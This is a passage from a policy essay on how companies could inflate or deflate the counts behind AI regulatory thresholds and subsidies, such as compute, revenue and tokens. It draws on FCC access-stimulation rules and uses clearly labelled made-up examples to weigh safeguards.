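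An overpriced deal with an affiliate might not have this effect, because the bill measures a developer together with its affiliates, as Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains. Measuring them together could mean counting only what the group pays outsiders. If the Commerce Department instead added the affiliates' figures together without removing payments between them, it would count some of the same money twice.

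Few developers would want to inflate their spending to be classed as very large, the highest category. A very large developer must hire a licensed outside organisation to send the Commerce Department an assessment of the developer's safety measures every six months, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank. The assessors would earn more if more developers qualified, but they have no obvious way to increase a developer's spending. If a developer overpaid for computing for some other reason, the payment would stay in its total for three years.

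## Writing thresholds and charges that resist bought volume

Legislators can counter bought volume by no longer paying for volume, leaving suspicious sales out of the count, measuring over a longer period, or letting an official overrule the number. Most of these safeguards also help a company that wants a low count, as most AI developers do. For example, if a law ignored sales that the seller had financed, a developer just over a revenue threshold would look for sales it could describe as seller-financed.

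| Safeguard | What it stops | What it costs | Who may get the wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the payment per unit, or replacing a sudden threshold with a gradual scale | Buying volume for profit | Less support for heavy users | Honest providers with unusually high use |
| Leaving out or revaluing sales that the seller financed | Circular contracts | Disputes over what shares and services are worth | Developers that escape duties by relabelling sales |
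| Averaging over months | Last-minute purchases | Slower coverage of fast-growing services | Companies whose traffic is changing steadily |
| Requiring two measures | Cheap padding of one number | A second set of accounts | Developers that are large on only one measure |
| Letting a regulator designate or exempt | Results that the count gets wrong | Less certainty | Companies that can't gather evidence in time |
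| Anti-circumvention clauses, records and penalties | Hidden payments | Paperwork and loss of privacy | Companies that offer free trials or discounts |

### Taking away the reward

The FCC's 2019 telephone rules barred access stimulators from charging long-distance carriers for tandem switching and transport to their exchanges. The FCC's *Additional provisions applicable to Access Stimulation traffic* (2021) gives a company 45 days from when it starts access stimulation to "Not bill any Interexchange Carrier" (a long-distance carrier) for these services. Bill-and-keep would end the remaining access charges for all carriers.

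Some people lose when a payment ends, and several thousand users of free conference lines and similar services asked the FCC to keep the old system. In a report for the access-stimulating companies, Daniel Ingberman argued that bringing calls to a little-used rural network spread its costs more widely and so lowered local prices. The FCC replied that he hadn't shown that local customers became cheaper to serve, and that his model assumed away the charges in dispute. It expected people who valued a conference line at more than its cost to pay for it.

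Neither the EU AI Act nor the American state laws require one company to pay another by the token, so AI regulators have no such charge to abolish, but they can avoid creating one. A state that wants schools to use AI tutors could pay each school $20 a pupil instead of paying the tutoring company for tokens. The company would then gain nothing by making its tutor give longer answers, though a school whose pupils use the tutor often would get no more per pupil than one whose pupils never use it.

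The equivalent reform for a threshold is to make obligations rise gradually instead of jumping when a company crosses it. The jump can be very large. The tax Senator Sanders proposed in the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) would require a company whose AI businesses take in more than $200 million in a calendar year to issue enough new shares to give the government half the company.

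Suppose investors value a company with $199 million in receipts at $4 billion. Another $1.1 million in sales would take it past $200 million and cost its owners half their stake, or $2 billion. If the government's share instead rose evenly from zero at $200 million to half at $400 million, the same sales would cost them about $1 million. Gradual scales suit taxes and fees better than safety duties, because a developer can't sensibly carry out only part of a duty such as protecting its model from theft.

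Legislators can also base a threshold on something extra use doesn't change. The data-centre electricity tax that Leddy describes applies only to sites above a certain power capacity. Running the chips harder increases the tax on a large site but doesn't make a small site liable for it.

### Sales that the seller paid for

The July text of the FRONTIER Act measures a developer "together with its affiliates, collectively". Sanders's bill treats companies under common control as "a single person". These clauses stop a group from splitting itself up to stay under a threshold. They prevent inflation only if the regulator excludes sales within the group, and the FRONTIER Act's definitions don't require that.

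The bill's definition of an affiliate also has an odd gap. It refers to control "through an intermediary", where company law usually says "directly or indirectly". Read literally, it might leave out a subsidiary that the developer owns outright with no intermediary.

Affiliate rules don't cover most circular contracts, because a developer doesn't control a start-up just by owning a tenth of it. Legislators need a separate rule about price. California's vetoed SB 1047 had one for computing. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the bill valued training at "the average market prices of cloud compute". The developer described earlier, which paid $4 for a $2 chip-hour, would have added only $2 to its total. The FRONTIER Act's spending test has no such clause.

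Legislators could do the same for revenue by adopting in law the accounting rule that subtracts whatever a company pays a customer beyond the value of what it receives in return. For the earlier developer, with $50 million in circular sales and $460 million in other revenue, the revenue counted would be $470 million if the start-ups' shares were worth $10 million, and $510 million if they were worth the full $50 million.

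Sanders's bill comes closest to this, because it borrows tax-code rules that subtract refunds and price reductions from gross receipts. H.R. 10044 instead adds certain related-party transactions, which suits a tax because taxpayers want a low figure.

The subtraction is risky for a threshold that imposes duties. A developer with $520 million in revenue could give $40 million to its customers, report $480 million and escape those duties. A law could prevent this by letting only the regulator make the subtraction.

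### Longer measuring periods

The FRONTIER Act recalculates its 36-month total on the first day of every month, so a developer or customer gains little by moving a large order from January to December.

But a total, unlike an average, doesn't dilute a one-off purchase. A circular contract that adds $20 million in one month stays in the total at full value for three years. One month over the threshold is also enough to make a developer count as large. After the law's first year, a developer would have 90 days from when it "first qualifies" as large to publish a safety framework. Requiring six consecutive months above the threshold would make a brief purchase useless. The FCC already requires six months below its ratio before a company loses the access-stimulation label.

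Using the median instead of the average stops only buyers who start late in the measurement period. If someone adds 6 million accounts to the chatbot with 44 million monthly users in the last of six months, the average reaches 45 million but the median stays at 44 million. Adding 2 million accounts in each of three months brings both to 45 million, and at the earlier made-up prices this costs €1.3 million instead of €3.3 million.

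Averages also delay coverage. A service that jumps from 20 million to 60 million users needs four months at the higher level before its six-month average passes 45 million. Averaging does not protect an honest company from a steady trend either. NTCA (2019) told the FCC that some rural areas had reached ratios of 4.5:1 because their customers were making fewer calls, and a three-month average would not lower a ratio that stays at that level.

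### Cost and compute as separate triggers

Casper and colleagues want legal duties to be "independently triggered by separate thresholds for cost and compute" because, they argue, a developer can lower either one by raising the other. Machine-written training data takes a lot of computing but costs little, while human-written data is expensive but takes no computing to produce. A developer that hired writers to stay under a compute threshold would still cross a cost threshold.

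They also see each measure as a backup for the other. A developer that can only estimate the operations behind the answers it buys still knows from the bill what it spent. A count of operations, in turn, doesn't depend on the price of an operation, which varies from chip to chip.

This argument concerns undercounting. If either measure alone triggers the duties, anyone trying to exceed a threshold can choose whichever measure is cheaper to inflate. The table assumes thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million, and uses the earlier estimate that the cheapest padding costs about $35 million per 10^26 operations.

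| Developer | Operations | Cost | Covered if either is enough | Covered only if both are met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary developer | 5 × 10^25 | $60 million | No | No |
| Same developer after padding | Just over 10^26 | About $78 million | Yes | No |
| Developer that buys expert-written data | 5 × 10^25 | $300 million | Yes | No |
| Leading developer | 2 × 10^26 | $280 million | Yes | Yes |

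Requiring both measures blocks the padding but exempts the third developer, whose model may be just as capable. California's legislators tried each design in turn. In May 2024, SB 1047 covered a model that passed 10^26 operations or was likely to perform as well as one that had. The final version required 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million. *Legal Considerations* notes that the cost test changed nothing at first, because a run of that size already cost more than $100 million, but would have excluded cheaper runs as computing prices fell. The test would also have excluded runs that reached 10^26 operations only through cheap padding.

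A law could use both designs by requiring an itemised report when either threshold is passed and imposing the expensive duties only when both are. The regulator could then see from the report whether operations had risen far more than spending.

Taxpayers want a low number, so H.R. 10044 sensibly taxes the higher of its two amounts. A subsidy should instead follow the lower of two measures, because its recipients want a high number.

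### A two-part test for an AI provider

The FCC's 2011 test looked first for revenue sharing and then for unusual traffic. Both parts can be adapted to AI.

Suppose a state pays AI providers once a year for serving small businesses, at $2 for every million tokens the businesses use between October and December. A made-up provider, Larkfield, has genuine customers who use 300 billion tokens in that period, so the state pays it $600,000. Larkfield also signs up a marketing firm, which pays $30,000 for a subscription and runs 180 billion tokens of pointless requests. Larkfield gives the firm $1 per million tokens as "partner support", or $180,000. The state pays Larkfield another $360,000 for the firm's tokens. After spending $72,000 on computing and a net $150,000 on the firm, Larkfield makes $138,000 from the arrangement.

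The first part of the test would ask whether Larkfield's agreement with a customer would, in the FCC's words, "directly or indirectly result in a net payment to the other party", including its affiliates. The payment must also rise with the customer's use. The second part would ask whether the customer shows at least two of these signs:

- it accounts for more than 25% of the provider's counted tokens
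- it opens fewer than 20% of the answers
- its use falls by more than half in the month after the counting period.

| Customer | Pays Larkfield | Gets back | Share of tokens | Answers opened | Use in January | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation agency | $60,000 | $12,000 volume discount | 12% | 97% | Down 5% | Counts |
| Toy shop | $20,000 | Nothing | 4% | 90% | Down 80% | Counts |
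| Charity testing the model | Nothing | $10,000 fixed grant | 2% | 10% | Down 80% | Counts |
| Marketing firm | $30,000 | $180,000 | 37.5% | 3% | Down 95% | Excluded |

The toy shop is simply busy before Christmas. The charity looks more suspicious because it receives a net payment and shows two of the three signs, but its grant doesn't depend on how much it uses the model. Larkfield could exploit this by calling its payment to the marketing firm a fixed grant. The regulator would then need to check whether next year's grant depended on this year's token use. The FCC's definition covers implied and unwritten agreements for that reason.

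Excluding the marketing firm cuts Larkfield's claim from $960,000 to $600,000. Larkfield has still spent $222,000 on computing and the firm, so the scheme loses money.

Some payments will stay hidden, as they did in the telephone business. Even without proof of a net payment, the state could hold back the money for any customer that showed all three signs until the provider explained them. This would sometimes catch an honest company, such as a large online retailer that has a model check every December payment for fraud, reads only the alerts and uses the model much less in January. Its provider would be paid late but would not lose the money.

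A simpler rule would have made the scheme pointless. If the state had paid the lower of $2 per million tokens and half of what each customer paid in cash, the marketing firm's 180 billion tokens would have earned Larkfield at most $15,000. But providers would then get nothing for serving businesses that can't afford to pay.

The net-payment test also fails for revenue thresholds, because in a circular contract the customer pays the provider with money the provider gave it. If Larkfield gave a start-up $50 million and the start-up spent all of it on Larkfield's tokens, the net payment would be zero. Regulators would need the subtraction rule for such contracts.

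### Growth is a poor warning sign

Larkfield would stay under the 2011 telephone test's limit of 100% growth in a year. If its customers used 285 billion tokens in the same three months a year earlier, the inflated total of 480 billion is an increase of 68%.

Many honest AI services would fail the growth test, because a service that grows by 6% a month doubles in a year. Google's reported monthly tokens roughly doubled between May and July 2025. A provider set up solely to collect the subsidy would escape the test in its first year. When two companies worried that the test would catch new businesses, the FCC answered that it couldn't be calculated without traffic from the year before.

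The ratio of incoming to outgoing traffic doesn't transfer to language models either, because it varies widely in legitimate use. A model that summarizes a 50,000-token contract in 500 tokens takes in 100 tokens for each one it produces. A model that writes a 2,000-token story from a 20-token request produces 100 tokens for each one it takes in.

The three signs in Larkfield's case are better, but each has a weakness. Unopened answers are informative when the provider stores results for the customer to collect later. In a live chat, the software delivers every answer automatically, so the provider can't tell whether anyone read it. A customer could also write a short program to open every stored file.

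A provider could evade the 25% test by splitting the marketing firm's work among 20 front companies, each with less than 2% of the tokens. Regulators would have to count customers as one if they have the same owner or if the same person pays their bills.

The drop after the reporting date is more expensive to hide. If Larkfield kept the marketing firm running for another three months to hide it, it would spend another $222,000, more than the scheme earned, and the state would pay nothing for those months. But this sign works only where counting stops on a known date, and a relay company paid for every minute of the year had no reason to stop inflating its minutes.

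The cut-offs of 25%, 20% and a half are made up. A regulator would have to test them on ordinary customers' records before using them, as the FCC did with NTCA's figures on rural carriers.

### Fixed lines and official judgement

The EU AI Act sets a fixed compute threshold but lets officials make exceptions in both directions. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. With the notification, the developer can submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

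These powers reduce the effect of a wrong count, whether it is too high or too low. But the timing works against a developer whose count others have inflated. The developer has about two weeks to prepare its case, while Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. The article expressly offers a later reassessment only when the Commission itself designated the model. If a developer learned a year later that a data vendor had generated vast amounts of useless text, Article 52 would give it no clear way to reopen the question.

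The FRONTIER Act's July text is more rigid. Its definitions have no exemption for an individual model, and the official who could raise its thresholds couldn't apply the Act to a dangerous model just below one. A higher threshold couldn't take effect until at least 180 days after publication.

There is a good case for this rigidity. Developers can estimate compute before training, so they know whether a rule will apply. *Legal Considerations* points out that under a vague definition, some companies comply with rules that don't cover them and others break rules that do. Courts are also less likely to strike down a number in a statute than one set by an agency.

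The case for judgement is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. The paper cites Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Casper and colleagues suggest reviewing the standards as often as every three months. Frequent reviews would keep the standards up to date, but a developer could begin a four-month training run under one standard and finish it under another.

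A fixed threshold also lets a buyer work out exactly how much to buy. In the made-up health plan that pays $250,000 for 100 million questions, a company with 95 million could reach the threshold at a total cost of $200,000. If there were an even chance that the plan would disregard bought questions, the expected reward would fall to $125,000, less than the cost, so the company wouldn't bother. But an honest company with 101 million questions would want assurance that its $250,000 was safe. The plan could provide that if it listed its grounds for disregarding questions and had to prove them within a set time.

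The cheaper it is to buy a higher count, the more judgement a rule based on that count needs. Training compute is expensive to add and mostly under the developer's control, so a fixed threshold is reasonable. Registered business users are much cheaper to buy, so their number is better used as evidence than as an automatic trigger, which is more or less how the AI Act treats it.

### Anti-circumvention clauses, records and penalties

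Anti-circumvention clauses in technology law mostly address artificially low counts. The EU's Digital Markets Act, for instance, forbids companies from splitting up their services to stay under its thresholds. Neither the AI Act's Article 52 nor the FRONTIER Act's definitions require a regulator to ignore activity that someone bought to raise a count.

A rule meant to stop developers from keeping their compute counts low can make the counts easier to inflate. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that compute thresholds take account of inference, because using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute on each answer can make up for roughly 100 times less training compute. If legislators added up all of a model's inference compute, every paid conversation would raise the count. They could avoid this by counting the compute a model uses per answer, which doesn't change with the number of customers.

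A clause against inflated counts might exclude any unit that someone paid for, directly or indirectly, to change the count. The regulator would then have to prove the payer's purpose, which was the difficulty with needless therapy visits. Without the words about purpose, the clause would also exclude usage prompted by a $10 credit for new users or an advert for a chatbot. An exemption for small credits open to everyone would protect most ordinary promotions.

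The regulator would need records to enforce it. For each customer above, say, 5% of the counted volume, a provider could keep its contracts and a list of payments in both directions throughout the measuring period. Casper and colleagues warn that detailed reports are a burden and that sharing them with a regulator creates a security risk. Requiring records only for the largest customers reduces both the burden and the risk.

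The FRONTIER Act's yearly audits wouldn't replace these records. The developer and its auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, but the audit checks whether the developer follows its safety framework, not whether its revenue or compute figures are right.

In the telephone cases, the long-distance carriers that paid the bills did much of the policing. With most AI thresholds, nobody pays by the unit, so a competitor may be the only outsider with a strong motive to complain.

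Penalties have to be large enough to make up for the schemes that go undetected. Suppose Larkfield has a 20% chance of getting caught. Losing the state's payment wouldn't be enough to deter it, because four times in five it makes $138,000 and one time in five it loses $222,000. An added fine of about $330,000 would bring its expected profit to zero. With a 5% chance of getting caught, the fine would have to be about $2.4 million. A state could get the same result with a smaller fine by checking the largest customers before it pays.

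### When a rival bought the volume

All this assumes that the company with the high count arranged it. If a competitor did, penalising the counted company would give the competitor what it wanted. The telephone rules have a similar problem, because the 6:1 test doesn't require proof of revenue sharing. Someone could, in theory, flood an innocent company with calls and leave it to seek a waiver. Aureon, the Iowa hub operator, warned that long-distance carriers would have a reason to increase the traffic themselves once the local companies had to pay for transport. The FCC dismissed this because Aureon hadn't explained how the carriers would do it.

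The explanation is easier with Sanders's tax. A competitor could use a few front companies to buy $1.1 million of tokens from the developer with $199 million in receipts, and the developer's owners would have to give up half the company even though it had only accepted new customers. The developer could refund the money, but the tax rules that the bill borrows subtract refunds made during the year, so discovering the scheme the following January might be too late. The competitor wouldn't gain the $2 billion that the owners lost, and the developer would keep its cash and staff, but few other AI measures would let an outsider do so much damage with so little money.

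A fair rule would penalize whoever paid for the volume. It would let the company whose total was inflated subtract the purchases, even after the reporting date, if it reported them promptly and showed who had paid. Some evidence of payment is essential, because any company that had just crossed a threshold would have an incentive to claim falsely that someone else had inflated its total.

The right outcome also depends on what the count stands for. Fake users don't make a platform more influential, so a regulator can subtract them and end the extra duties. But training compute that a rival secretly paid for may still have improved the model. If it did, the developer should keep the safety duties, even though the rival tricked it into them.

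While the regulator investigates, it could postpone any measure that is hard to undo, such as handing over half the company's shares. The developer could meanwhile keep reporting safety incidents, which does little harm if the count turns out to be wrong.
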